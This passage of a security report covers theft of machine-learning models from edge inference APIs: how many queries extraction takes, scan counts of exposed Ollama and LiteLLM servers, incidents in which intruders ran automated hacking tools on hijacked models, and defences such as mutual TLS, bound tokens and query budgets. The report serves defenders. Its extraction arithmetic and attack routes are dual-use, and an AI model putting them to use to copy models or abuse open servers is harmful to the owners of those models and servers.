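| 20 ms, one photograph at a time | 100 | 50 | 17 minutes |
| 200 ms, up to 100 photographs at a time | 1 | 5 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 200 ms, up to 100 photographs at a time | 10 | 50 | 17 minutes |
| 200 ms, up to 100 photographs at a time | 100 | 500 | 1 minute 40 seconds |

An attacker who keeps ten requests in progress can copy a model as quickly from the slow server as from the fast one. With a hundred requests in progress, copying from the slow server is ten times faster, because the extra requests to the fast server only wait in a queue. An attacker may therefore collect answers more slowly from a small edge site than from a distant cloud service with many processors.

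Cloud services can accept requests very quickly. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder got into a company's cloud account in May 2026 and targeted a service offering large AI models. The case involved nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At that rate, 50,000 requests would take about half a minute. An edge site with a few processors would have difficulty matching that rate with a large language model, though it might with a small image classifier.

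The attacker's connection can be a tighter limit than the server. At 100 kilobytes each, 50,000 photographs total 5 gigabytes. A phone that uploads 20 megabits a second needs 33 minutes to send them, or half that with a second phone.

Latency matters most when each query depends on the previous answer, as in mapping a decision tree. But even then, extracting one of the BigML trees, which took 4,013 queries, would need only about 80 seconds at 20 milliseconds per query and 13 minutes at 200. With ActiveThief, the attacker can send each round's photographs all at once. Delay could become a real burden only in attacks that use millions of artificial images. Five million queries sent one by one would take 28 hours at 20 milliseconds and nearly 12 days at 200, but attackers can send these in batches as well.

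A server's permitted throughput is the number of answers it will give per second, per day and per month, both to one caller and to all callers together. When rating a server as a target, this matters much more than response time, so the claim that fast inference makes theft easy is mostly wrong.

### Whether anybody would notice

A team that reviews its logs every Monday may learn of a 17-minute collection almost a week after it happens. For this rating, the owner therefore has to compare how long the collection takes with how long somebody would take to notice it.

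Total traffic is a poor sign of theft. If 2,000 mechanics each send 40 photographs a day, the car-parts server handles 80,000 daily. A thief who spreads 50,000 queries over 30 days adds about 1,670 a day, or 2%. That would stand out on a single account, since it equals the work of about 42 mechanics. Spread over 50 accounts, it is only 33 photographs a day on each, fewer than a real customer sends. On a camera system, a thief using one camera's credentials would not look unusually busy, because a camera that submits five frames a second sends 50,000 in under three hours. But a new caller should be easy to spot if the system has a fixed list of cameras.

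The evidence on how long intruders go unnoticed comes from self-hosted language-model servers. In *LLMjacking evolved*, Clark (2026) of the security company Sysdig describes an intruder who used an open model server for about eight and a half hours on 12 June 2026 and came back two days later for three more sessions. Clark points out that logs on such a server help only if its owner watches them, and that usually nobody is watching a server left open to strangers. Owners who did look would see a busier processor and an open port, but little sign of what the processor was doing. An operator that staffs a monitoring centre should do better than the owners of these neglected machines, but an edge site can also have a neglected test server on it.

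Outsiders who find an open server may be unable to warn whoever runs it. Industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps and substations, present a similar problem. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that about 70% of the roughly 134,000 such systems visible on the internet are on consumer and mobile networks, where address records often name the carrier and not the organisation that runs the equipment. The carrier has no authority over the equipment's settings, so a warning may never reach that organisation. At a mobile edge site, the carrier at least runs the building or the host, but the inference API may belong to a developer whose name appears in no address record. Someone at the carrier would then have to know whom to call.

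### What a copy makes possible

A competitor with a copy of the car-parts model can launch an app, and a large customer with a copy can stop paying for one. The owner can estimate this commercial damage from the revenue at risk.

An attacker can also use a copy of a perception model, which tells a machine or a guard what a camera sees, to work out how to fool the original. Suppose an edge server runs intrusion detection for a remote site. Each experiment on the live system would send a picture to the server and might bring out a guard. With a copy, the attacker can test thousands of altered pictures at home. They can also use the copy's parameters to calculate, rather than guess, which small changes switch its answer from "person" to "no person". They then need to try only the best few on the real camera.

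An attack prepared on a copied model may fail against the original if the two disagree. By the estimate for CIFAR-10, a copy made with 50,000 label-only queries would still disagree with the original on about one picture in five. A disguise also has to work at the right distance and in the available light. Still, preparing an attack on a copy can save a great many queries, as it did when Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed faces from their copied model.

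That experiment also shows why a model trained on pictures of people deserves a high rating even if it has little commercial value.

### Three imaginary servers

Here is how the ratings combine for three invented but plausible cases:

| Server | Cost | Speed | Unnoticed | Use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-parts app: 60 requests a minute per account, monthly look at total traffic | High | High | High | Medium | High |
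| Intrusion-detection cameras: fixed list of callers, alarm for any new one | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Downloadable language model: no authentication, no limits | Low | High | High | Low | Low |

The camera system's low rating depends entirely on its list of callers. A thief who steals one camera's credentials can pose as that camera and collect 50,000 answers in an afternoon, which raises the overall rating to high. An owner should therefore repeat the assessment assuming that one credential has leaked.

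The server running the open language model gets a low rating for theft because a thief could download the same model. But it is the server most likely to attract strangers, and nearly all the published evidence about open AI servers is about machines like it.

### How many AI servers strangers can reach

Most scans look for Ollama, a free program for running language models locally. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and its API requires no credentials.

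The largest count of Ollama servers is in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026). SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the public internet, and combined 293 days of scans. Censys had already made a one-day count for *Ollama Drama* (2025). A later estimate, published on longform.social, compared Censys's records with those of Shodan, another scanning service. The security company Rapid7 made the most recent count in November 2026, and Cornelißen describes it in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). Rapid7 read the list of models on each open server without sending any prompts.

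Other counts cover more kinds of software. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Censys's figures for 44 AI-related products. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports Mysterium VPN's count of AI endpoints. Mysterium VPN sells privacy software, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz for LiteLLM, a popular gateway to language models.

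| Scan | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Ollama hosts | 21,100; about 10,600 without likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, published January 2026 | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 175,108 in 130 countries |
| longform.social | 11 May 2026 | Ollama deployments | About 25,000 to 30,000 |
| Censys, in Pogorelec | July 2026 | Addresses with any of 44 AI products | 267,915, up from 164,088 in October 2025 |
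| Mysterium VPN, in Paganini | September 2026 | AI endpoints | 36,769; 2% had an HTTP authentication gate |
| Wiz, in Shriki | September 2026 | LiteLLM gateways | Roughly 3,000; nearly one in ten took a default key or needed none |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675; signs of outside access on 4,209 |

The Wiz result is perhaps the most worrying for anyone planning an edge site. About a tenth of the gateways on the public internet let strangers reach the models behind them, which a gateway is supposed to prevent.

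### Why the totals differ

Three of these scans counted Ollama servers in 2026 or late 2025 and found about 10,600, 175,108 and 7,675. The length of the scan explains much of the difference. SentinelLABS got 175,108 by counting every host that appeared at any time in 293 days, and 36% of them appeared exactly once. A laptop exposed to the internet for one evening counts as much as a server that ran all year, and a home machine whose address changes may count several times. SentinelLABS also describes a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts that produced most of the observations, which is close to the 21,100 that Censys found on a single day.

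Honeypots, decoy servers that security researchers run to record what intruders do, also inflate the totals because scanners can mistake them for real servers. Censys found that over half of the Ollama hosts in its one-day count were on one of Amazon's networks, and most of those offered an implausible 49 or more services each. Excluding every host with more than 45 services cut the count by about half. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* reports that Rapid7 also warned that exposure figures should exclude probable decoys.

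The total also depends on where a scanner looks. Censys checks all 65,535 ports on a host, and over a quarter of the Ollama servers it found were on ports other than the default, so a scan of only the default port would miss them. The security company Intruder instead searched the public logs of website certificates for names such as "ai" and "llm", and collected just over two million hosts to examine. This method can find services that a search for one program would miss, but it misses any server without such a name.

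A visible server will not necessarily give a stranger 50,000 answers. Censys sent two harmless prompts to its 10,600 hosts, and only about 1,500 answered either one, though timeouts may explain some of the missing answers. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports a similar caution from Censys that exposure alone does not prove a system is vulnerable or compromised.

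Censys's total rose 63% in nine months, but 113,926 of the 267,915 addresses run n8n, a program for automating office workflows that people now use to connect AI agents to other services. An n8n server may hold valuable passwords but no model. A preview of the same research by Censys (2026) gave higher totals, with over 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000 the previous October. Both versions show growth of just over 60%, so the trend looks more reliable than the totals, but neither shows how much of the growth came from servers with a model worth copying.

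### What the scans leave out

None of these scans measured operators' edge servers. SentinelLABS found 56% of its hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, but that category includes home internet providers, and many of the machines are probably personal computers in homes. A second classification of the same hosts put 32% on telecom and residential networks and 32% with the largest cloud companies.

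A scan of the public internet could easily miss a mobile edge server. If the server's API accepts traffic only through local breakout, a scanner in a distant data centre gets no reply, but anyone with a SIM in the right area may get one. A low count of exposed servers would therefore not show that edge servers are safe. An operator would have to scan from inside its own mobile network to find out whether its servers are exposed.

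The models on the open hosts also differ from the typical edge model. The three most common families in the SentinelLABS data were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all of which anyone can download. Some hosts may have had privately trained models, but the number of Ollama servers mostly measures how much free processing power is exposed.

### What intruders have done with open servers

Intruders have used that processing power freely. On 4,209 of Rapid7's 7,675 servers (54.8%), the model list contained entries that looked like the work of outsiders. In Cornelißen's breakdown, where one server can appear in several categories, 3,091 servers had marker names, some of which included the server's own address. On 1,817, somebody had loaded a model from a bare internet address, so whoever controls that address learns that the server accepts commands and can make outgoing connections. Famous commercial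 models such as GPT-4o were listed on 1,190 servers, but these were probably small models under false names. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November.

Rapid7 inferred all this from names, and Ransomfeed notes that the scan did not establish that anyone had broken in or stolen data. But loading a model onto someone else's server takes more access than querying a model already there, so the owners of the marked servers should assume that strangers could also collect as many answers as they liked.

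The intruder Clark describes used a stranger's Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool. At each stage, the tool sent the model instructions for a task, such as identifying a piece of software, matching it to known flaws or picking passwords out of a captured file, and acted on the reply. The tool requested at least seven models by name, including three commercial ones that Ollama does not provide, so its developer had evidently built it for paid services and then switched to a free server. The intruder stole processing whatever the tool's purpose, which Clark leaves open because all the targets were practice systems on private networks.

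Symantec, another security company, caught a more aggressive tool with a honeypot in the summer of 2026. In *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, Markovic (2026) reports that the tool's operators told the model to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. A day later the honeypot received a mining script apparently meant for camera servers, which should interest anyone who runs video analysis at an edge site. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find model endpoints, use stolen keys or locate configuration files.

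Other reports fit the same pattern. Techzine describes a large campaign in January 2026 linked to a marketplace called silver.inc. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, August 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM gateways in which the intruders harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency. These intruders wanted processing power, passwords or money, and none of the reports describes anyone training a substitute model on the answers.

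None of these scans or incident reports records a model theft from an operator's edge server. This is limited reassurance, because a victim without good logs would have nothing to report. Honeypots are also unlikely to catch model theft, since a decoy that offers a free public model, or only pretends to have one, has nothing worth stealing.

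## Finding and closing the access-control gaps

An auditor can check an inference API in roughly the order an intruder would explore it, starting with whether the server responds to unknown clients and ending with flaws in its software. The published cases below come from self-hosted AI servers, mostly running Ollama or the gateway LiteLLM, and none from an operator's edge server. The faults involving SIM cards, neighbouring applications or several sites follow from how mobile edge computing works, and there is little public evidence of how often they occur.

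### A server that answers anyone

Inference servers often end up open because somebody needed to reach one from a second machine. For example, a developer who wants to test Ollama from a phone sets OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, which makes the program listen on all of the machine's IPv4 addresses. Anyone who can reach the port can then use the models too.

Docker, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers, can open the port without any change to Ollama's settings. Cornelißen points out that Ollama's own Docker example makes the port reachable from other machines. A rule in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't block this traffic because Docker routes it past the firewall. Publishing the port on 127.0.0.1 keeps it local, but in Docker versions before 28.0.0, other machines on the same network segment could still reach it. At an edge site, those machines may belong to other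 companies. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) also warns of tunnels left in place after a demonstration.

Two other common serving programs, vLLM (for language models) and Nvidia's Triton (for many kinds of model), accept requests from other machines as soon as they start.

| Program | Listens by default on | Credential required by default | Can a caller load models by default? |
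|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, 2026 | Its own machine only | None | Yes |
| vLLM, 2025 | All the machine's addresses | None, but the owner can set a key | No |
| Triton, 2025 | All the machine's addresses | None; a proxy in front has to authenticate callers | No, unless the owner enables it |

In 2025, setting an API key in vLLM protected only the API addresses beginning with /v1 and left others on the same port open. Defaults change between versions, so an auditor should test the running server as well as read its manual.

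Cornelißen's test for Ollama is to request the list of models from a different network, such as a phone's hotspot with no VPN. A reply in the expected format means the API is open, even if the list is empty. A timeout doesn't prove the API is closed, because the server may still answer on an IPv6 address, another port, a domain name or a tunnel. For an edge server, the auditor should repeat the test with a SIM connected at the site, since local breakout can hide the server from the internet.

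The owner fixes the fault by making the inference server listen only on a private address and putting a gateway that requires credentials in front of it. A proxy alone isn't enough. Cornelißen notes that the nginx example in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests, so the owner has to add the credential check.

### Trust based on where a request comes from

Even when the internet can't reach a mobile edge server, every subscriber whose traffic the operator steers to the site and every application on the same host could. The server's owner may wrongly assume that they are all entitled to use it. ETSI's *Study on MEC Security* (2024) describes such systems as shared by many tenants and stakeholders, with a large attack surface. NewMaxx makes a similar point about office networks, where a compromised laptop or a badly routed guest network can reach an "internal" API.

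To test whether the server accepts a caller's location as proof of identity, the auditor sends two requests without credentials, one from a phone with an ordinary prepaid SIM and the other from a test application on the same host. The server fails the test if it answers either request. Some gateways require tokens from phones but exempt a range of internal addresses, so the test application needs an address in that range.

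The usual fix for applications and fixed cameras is mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, which encrypts connections to secure websites, only the server presents a certificate, so the client remains anonymous. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, which proves that it holds the key without sending it. The server checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, then reads the client's name from it.

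The insurer's damage-estimation program would then connect to the car-parts gateway under its own name, so the gateway could apply that program's permissions. The inference server behind the gateway should accept only the gateway's certificate. An application that tries to connect directly to the server's port then fails before it can submit a photograph.

Someone has to issue, renew and revoke these certificates, and one that expires unnoticed can take a site out of service. A developer with more than a few sites will probably need a certificate management tool, which Raissi and colleagues included among the security measures they drew from ETSI's guidelines.

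A phone's SIM can also support a proper identity check if the operator cooperates. AKMA, defined by the mobile standards body 3GPP, derives application keys from credentials the SIM and the network already share. 3GPP's *Security aspects of enhancement of support for enabling edge applications* (2025) lists it as one way to set up a secure connection to the operator's own edge servers. With AKMA, a developer can tie a request to a subscription, but not to an account or a genuine copy of the app.

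Address filters are still worth keeping because they reduce the number of people who can attack the gateway, but they can't replace caller authentication.

### One key in every copy of the app

If a developer puts a single API key inside the phone app, everyone who installs the app has the key. An attacker can extract it by unpacking the app or intercepting their own phone's traffic, and then send requests from a laptop. Disguising the key in the code only delays the attacker.

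All 2,000 mechanics would also share one identity at the gateway, so the developer couldn't limit or suspend just one of them. Withdrawing the key would disable every copy of the app until users updated it. An auditor can find this fault by checking the gateway's log for thousands of phones using one credential, or by searching the published app for a long-lived secret.

The repair is to ship the app without a secret and let each installation earn its own credential:

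1. The mechanic signs in to the developer's sign-in service.
2. The app creates a pair of keys in the phone's secure hardware, which never releases the private one.
3. The app obtains a signed statement from the phone's platform that it is a genuine copy. Apple calls this service App Attest, and Google's equivalent is Play Integrity, which also assesses the device.
4. The sign-in service checks the statement and issues a short-lived access token under OAuth 2.0, the common standard for granting limited access to an API. The token includes a fingerprint of the phone's public key.
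5. With each photograph, the app sends the token and a fresh signature made with the private key.

Here is what such a token might contain and how the gateway uses it:

| Field | Example | Gateway's check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The developer's sign-in service | The signature matches that service's public key |
| Subject | Account 4817 | Which account's limits and history apply |
| Audience | The car-parts API | The token is for this API |
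| Scope | Query the car-parts model | The request stays within this permission |
| Expiry | 10:15, for a token issued at 10:00 | The time has not passed |
| Key fingerprint | A hash of the phone's public key | The caller holds the matching private key |

Attestation doesn't stop an attacker from running the genuine app on a genuine phone and automating its screen, feeding it one catalogue picture after another. This is slower than a script on a laptop, and each phone costs money, but a determined competitor could do it. Strict attestation may also lock out honest customers with old or modified phones, so the developer has to decide whether to refuse those phones or give them a smaller allowance.

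### A stolen token is good for 45,000 photographs

Many APIs use bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A short life limits the damage, but not enough to stop extraction. A token that lasts 15 minutes is valid for 900 seconds. If the server takes 20 milliseconds per answer, a thief who sends one query after another gets

900 / 0.02 = 45,000 answers.

A thief who gets 45,000 answers with one stolen token has 90% of the working figure of 50,000. On a server that processes photographs in batches of 100, at 200 milliseconds per batch, a thief with 100 requests in progress would get 450,000 answers before the token expired. Cutting the token's life to one minute would reduce the 45,000 to 3,000, but a thief who can steal one token can often steal another.

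A thief may not have to break into the sign-in service to get a token. According to ETSI's study, applications may save tokens in storage, and backups and replicas make leaks harder to trace. Encrypting the storage doesn't help if a malicious insider has the encryption key.

For applications on a MEC host, ETSI proposes binding each token to a certificate, using the internet standard RFC 8705. The application creates a pair of keys and obtains a certificate for the public one. It registers with the authorisation server, connects by mutual TLS and receives a token tied to that certificate. When it calls a service, it must connect with the same certificate. The service checks that the certificate matches the token, then checks the permissions. A thief who has copied only the token can't make that connection. The key fingerprint in the car-parts token gives phones the same protection, but the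 phone signs each request instead of presenting a client certificate.

A thief who also steals the private key can still impersonate the application, so ETSI proposes keeping the key in tamper-resistant hardware. Software can use the hardware to sign data but can't read the key. The hardware also measures the software around it and signs the measurements as evidence. A verifier compares them with known good values, and the authorisation server issues a certificate only if they match.

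None of this stops an intruder who controls the running application, because the intruder can request signatures from the hardware just as the application does. Only a limit on that caller's total use would restrict how many answers the intruder could collect.

### Checking tokens at the site or at a central server

The gateway can check a token by verifying the signature and fields itself, using a stored copy of the sign-in service's public key, or by asking a central server whether the token is still valid. The choice matters more at an edge site than in a data centre, because the central server may be far away and the link to it may fail.

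Suppose a round trip to the central server takes 30 milliseconds. Asking about every photograph would lengthen a 20-millisecond answer to 50 milliseconds, which could remove much of the benefit of running the model nearby. A local check typically takes less than a millisecond, but the gateway won't know that the developer has withdrawn a token until it expires. The number of answers a thief can still collect after the withdrawal is at most the server's rate multiplied by that delay. At 50 answers a second, the options compare as follows:

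| Method | Added delay | Answers a thief can get after withdrawal | If the link to the centre fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local check, 15-minute tokens | Under 1 ms | Up to 45,000 | Existing tokens work until they expire |
| Central check on every request | About 30 ms | Almost none | The site rejects everyone or stops checking |
| Central check, result kept for 60 seconds | About 30 ms, once a minute per token | Up to 3,000 | Recently checked tokens work for up to a minute |
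| Local check, plus a list of withdrawn tokens sent every 10 seconds | Under 1 ms | Up to 500 | The list goes out of date; existing tokens work until they expire |

The last option suits most edge sites. It adds almost no delay, and the site can keep serving existing callers through a short interruption. During a longer one, callers can't renew their tokens unless the site can issue its own. A developer whose cameras must work through an outage might give the site a local issuer with narrow permissions, or accept the cameras' certificates directly.

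A central check is reasonable for rare and dangerous operations, such as exporting a model, where a 30-millisecond delay doesn't matter. The gateway should reject these operations if it can't reach the centre. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the check by interrupting the link.

### A valid caller who can reach every model

Some gateways check only that a token is genuine, then forward the request wherever the caller asks. This often happens when a server starts with one model that every signed-in caller may use, and nobody revisits that rule when the developer adds a second model.

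To find the fault, the auditor takes a valid token for an ordinary account and requests something the account isn't permitted to use, such as the company's unreleased model for lorries. The gateway should refuse this request, as well as requests for older or newer versions of a permitted model, unless the account is entitled to those versions.

The repair is a list of permissions that denies everything it doesn't mention. For the car-parts company, it might look like this:

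| Caller | Query car-parts model | Query lorry model | List models | Load, copy or delete models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic's account | Yes | No | No | No |
| Insurer's application | Yes | No | No | No |
| Developer's test team | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release system | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The gateway has to read the model's name from the same part of the request as the inference server does. Triton's HTTP interface puts the name in the URL, but many language-model APIs put it in the request body. For those APIs, a gateway that checks only the URL can't distinguish between models and would let requests for all of them through. Aliases such as "latest" also need care, because permission to use "latest" automatically covers whatever model the developer releases next.

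Narrow permissions also reduce the damage from a stolen credential. Someone who steals the insurer's key can try to copy only one model, and only by querying it.

### Management endpoints beside the inference API

A caller who can copy a model's weights doesn't need to query it 50,000 times to reproduce it. The danger is greatest in programs that offer management endpoints on the same port as inference. Cornelißen explains that anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can load, copy and create models on it as well as use them. Callers can also send a model from the server to an outside registry, where others can download it.

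An auditor should use an ordinary customer's credential to request the list of models, because a server that returns it may well allow more harmful operations too. Outgoing traffic can also reveal the access-control gap, and NewMaxx recommends looking for uploads to unfamiliar registries.

The safest arrangement is to put the server's management endpoints on a second network connection, to a separate management network that only the release system and a few administrators' machines can reach, each with its own certificate. If a program can't separate management requests from inference requests, the gateway should forward only requests to the inference addresses customers need and reject all others. A list of forbidden addresses is riskier, because an upgrade may add a management endpoint that isn't on the list.

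Outgoing connections need limits as well. Cornelißen advises allowing connections only to the registries the owner uses, so that an intruder can't load a model from elsewhere. This also blocks most attempts to send the weights out. The owner should also give the inference program read-only access to the weights and require credentials for the storage that holds them.

An intruder might also bypass the API and copy the whole virtual machine. ETSI's study describes an attacker who takes a snapshot and runs it as a second instance. ETSI notes that the orchestrator's initial check on the package doesn't address later threats, and proposes repeating the attestation while the application runs and suspending any application that fails.

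Attestation detects altered software, so it does not detect an exact copy of a machine. To protect against copying, the developer can encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to an instance that passes attestation on an approved host. The copied machine would then hold only encrypted weights, unless the snapshot included the decrypted weights in memory. Preventing that requires hardware that encrypts memory.

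### Sites that drift apart

A developer with 40 edge sites can end up with 40 different configurations, while a cloud deployment may have only one. An engineer may open a port at one site to investigate a faulty camera and forget to close it. Another site may be offline during an update and come back with the old rules. A partner in a different region may use its own gateway, with its own defaults.

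The thief needs only the weakest site, because the same model runs at all of them. If each site has a 2% chance of an open fault at any moment, and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one of 40 sites is open is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

An auditor who checks only the headquarters' test site will learn little about the other sites. The auditor should send the same permitted and forbidden requests to every site and compare the results, including the software versions.

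The developer can reduce drift by keeping one approved configuration and having each site apply it automatically, overwriting local changes. Temporary exceptions should have an end date. A site that can't show it has the current configuration should stop serving new callers, at least for valuable models. Controlling every site from one configuration makes the configuration system an attractive target, so changes to it need a second person's approval.

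Moving or closing a site creates another gap. ETSI recommends that when an application stops, the infrastructure manager wipe the application's cryptographic and privacy-sensitive data before releasing its memory and storage. It also recommends that the operator keep a secure record when it deletes the application package. Model weights may not count as cryptographic or privacy-sensitive data, so the developer's contract should explicitly require wiping them. Otherwise, the next tenant could receive a disk that still contains the model.

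### Flaws in the server and the gateway

Good settings can't fully protect defective software. The Ollama flaw CVE-2026-7482 let an attacker without credentials read parts of the server's memory. NewMaxx reports that these could include API keys, other users' conversations and the settings passed to the program. The security company Cyera disclosed the flaw, which was rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity, on 5 May 2026.

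Ollama had fixed the flaw on 25 February in version 0.17.1. The release notes did not label the release a security update, so a team that installs only labelled security fixes could have stayed exposed for more than two months. When NewMaxx published the account on 10 May, nobody had confirmed an attack on a particular victim, but an attack would leave no errors in the server's log.

NewMaxx advises restricting access to the server first and upgrading second, because the management endpoints require no credential even in the corrected version. The owner then has to restart the program, since the old version keeps running until then. The owner also needs to replace any key or password that was in an exposed server's memory. Otherwise an intruder could return with a valid credential and pass every check at the gateway.

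A flaw in the gateway can be worse, because the gateway may hold credentials for all the models behind it. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz's honeypots recorded attackers running commands on the server and stealing credentials. In the LiteLLM attacks that Gund and Maniath describe, intruders also set up ways to keep their access. Replacing the stolen keys won't remove such an intruder, so the owner should rebuild an affected gateway from a clean copy.

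Anyone running LiteLLM should compare the installed version with the project's security advisories, including the one for CVE-2026-42271. The gateway's administration pages belong on the management network, and its default keys must be removed before the first customer connects. Giving each site's gateway its own credentials, valid only for the models at that site, keeps a break-in at one site from exposing the other sites.

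### What the ETSI and 3GPP rules cover

An operator may assure a developer that its edge platform complies with ETSI or 3GPP security specifications. This is useful to know, but the specifications mostly protect the operator's own services:

| Connection | What the specifications say |
|---|---|
| Application to the MEC platform's services, such as location | ETSI requires support for TLS 1.2 or 1.3 and uses OAuth 2.0 tokens; client certificates are optional |
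| Edge software on the phone to the operator's edge servers | 3GPP requires TLS and authorisation, but leaves much of the client's authentication to the implementer |
| Developer's edge application to the operator's edge server | 3GPP requires mutual authentication, and the operator's server decides what the application may use |
| App on the phone to the edge software on the same phone | 3GPP recommends mutual authentication |
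| App on the phone to the developer's inference API | No specific rules; the developer decides |
| Another application to the developer's inference API | The developer can adopt ETSI's token pattern |

ETSI's study explains that the rules in ETSI's *General principles, patterns and common aspects of MEC Service APIs* (2024) require OAuth 2.0 for the service APIs that its MEC group has defined. An API for recognising car parts isn't one of them. Even for the APIs it covers, ETSI leaves the authorisation server and the method of assigning permissions out of scope. The specifications reviewed by Nencioni and colleagues also call for control over how often a client calls an API and make the application responsible for access to its users' content.

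3GPP's specification makes a similar division. One server lists the available edge services for the phone, another helps the phone use them, and a third runs the developer's application. The specification secures the connections among these servers and to the edge software on the phone. It sets no rules for the traffic between the phone's app and the developer's application, which carries the photographs and answers.

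The tokens 3GPP specifies contain an issuer, a subject, an audience, a scope and an expiry time, much like the car-parts token. But they are bearer tokens, so a developer who copies the design for an inference API should add a key fingerprint.

ETSI proposed certificate-bound tokens and hardware-held keys in a non-binding study. It included binding security work in the phase of MEC standardisation that began in 2024. One result, *Support for Security Monitoring and Management* (2026), specifies how a MEC system can report security data and receive instructions, such as an order to respond to an alert. The dedicated monitoring function is optional.

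An auditor shouldn't accept compliance with either set of rules as evidence that an inference API is secure. The contract between the operator, the developer and any cloud partner should name who authenticates callers, who sets permissions and who can revoke a credential at night.

### When the thief is a customer

A competitor can get all the access that extraction requires by opening an account, paying the bill and passing every check described here. The gateway is working correctly when it admits this competitor to the car-parts model. Zhou and colleagues list extraction among the aims of the "query-only user", who sees only what the API returns and has a limited number of queries.

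Access control still helps against model theft because it links each query to an account. Sysdig describes the capacity of open model servers as "unmetered and unattributed". When customers have proper credentials, the developer can count one customer's queries, suspend that customer without disturbing the other 1,999, and show a court which account sent the queries. To make this possible, the gateway needs to log the account, token identifier, key fingerprint, model and version, site, and time of each request.

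An account may not identify the person stealing the model. The thief may be using a stolen credential, or may have opened 50 accounts under invented names and divided the queries among them. The developer can make this harder by allowing only a few phones per account and verifying the business behind each one, so that a thief who wants 50 accounts has to present 50 plausible businesses.

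## Limiting queries and what each answer reveals

How much of a model a caller can copy depends on how many answers the caller gets and how much each one reveals. Copying a digit recogniser on Amazon's service took 650 queries because the service returned precise probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues needed 65,000 queries to copy the same kind of model from its labels alone. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an attacker who sees probabilities finishes on the first day, while one who sees only labels needs 65 days. Without a limit, a server that gives 50 answers a second would return all 65,000 labels in 22 minutes.

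A model's owner needs to limit both the number of queries and how much each answer reveals. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes extraction attacks as relatively easy without access controls or query limits. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) recommends less precise answers as well as rate limits. The experiments below come from laboratories and cloud services, not operators' edge servers, and the budgets for the car-parts company are worked examples.

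### How a token bucket works

Gateways often limit short-term traffic with an algorithm called a token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds up to *C* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each photograph costs one token, and the gateway rejects a request that finds the bucket empty. (These tokens are only a count. They have nothing to do with the access tokens that identify a caller.) When a request arrives, the gateway works out how many tokens the bucket now holds:

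tokens = min(*C*, tokens left last time + *r* × seconds since then)

In any period of *t* seconds, a caller can therefore get at most *C* + *rt* answers.

Suppose the bucket holds ten tokens and gains one a second. A mechanic who quickly photographs six parts gets six immediate answers, and the bucket is full again six seconds later. A script that sends 50 photographs a second gets ten immediate answers and then one a second, which leaves processor time for other customers. But the script can still collect more than 86,000 answers in a day, so the operator also needs to limit total queries over weeks or months.

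A token bucket is a poor way to enforce a monthly budget. If it holds 5,000 tokens and refills at 5,000 a month, a new caller can take 10,000 answers in the first month. A counter that resets on the first of the month similarly lets a caller take 5,000 answers on the last evening and another 5,000 the next morning. The gateway can avoid both problems by recording each caller's daily total and limiting the sum of the last 30.

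The gateway should count photographs rather than requests, because many inference servers accept a batch of inputs in one request. It should count them against the account rather than the access token, because callers could otherwise reset their allowance by signing in again. It also has to store the totals so that they survive a restart.

### Setting the monthly budget

The budget should come from the upper end of legitimate use. Suppose the car-parts company finds that 95% of its 2,000 mechanics send fewer than 2,500 photographs a month, 99% send fewer than 5,000, and all but four send fewer than 10,000. Its options are:

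| Monthly budget per account | Customers who would reach it | Time for one account to collect 50,000 | Accounts needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 | 20 months | 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 10 months | 10 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 5 months | 5 |

A budget of 5,000 queries seems reasonable, since the company can call 20 customers. Before trusting the figures, the company should check its busiest accounts, because someone already stealing the model would make heavy use look normal.

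A competitor who has the right pictures can copy a model with far fewer than the working figure of 50,000 queries. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tested an attack based on MixMatch, a training method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled pictures. With 8,000 queries that returned only labels, the attack produced a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 91.7% accurate, against 95.6% for the original. One account with a monthly budget of 5,000 queries could collect that many answers in its second month. The attack's pictures came from the same benchmark as the original's training data, so a real competitor would probably do worse, but a catalogue of car parts would be a close substitute. A monthly budget makes this competitor slower and easier to notice, but it won't reliably keep the model safe.

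Counting every query an account has ever made helps against thieves who spread their queries over a long time. An account that passes 50,000 photographs can be flagged for someone to review. It shouldn't be blocked automatically, because an honest mechanic will eventually pass that number too. The count should carry over when the model is replaced, because the old answers still have value to a thief.

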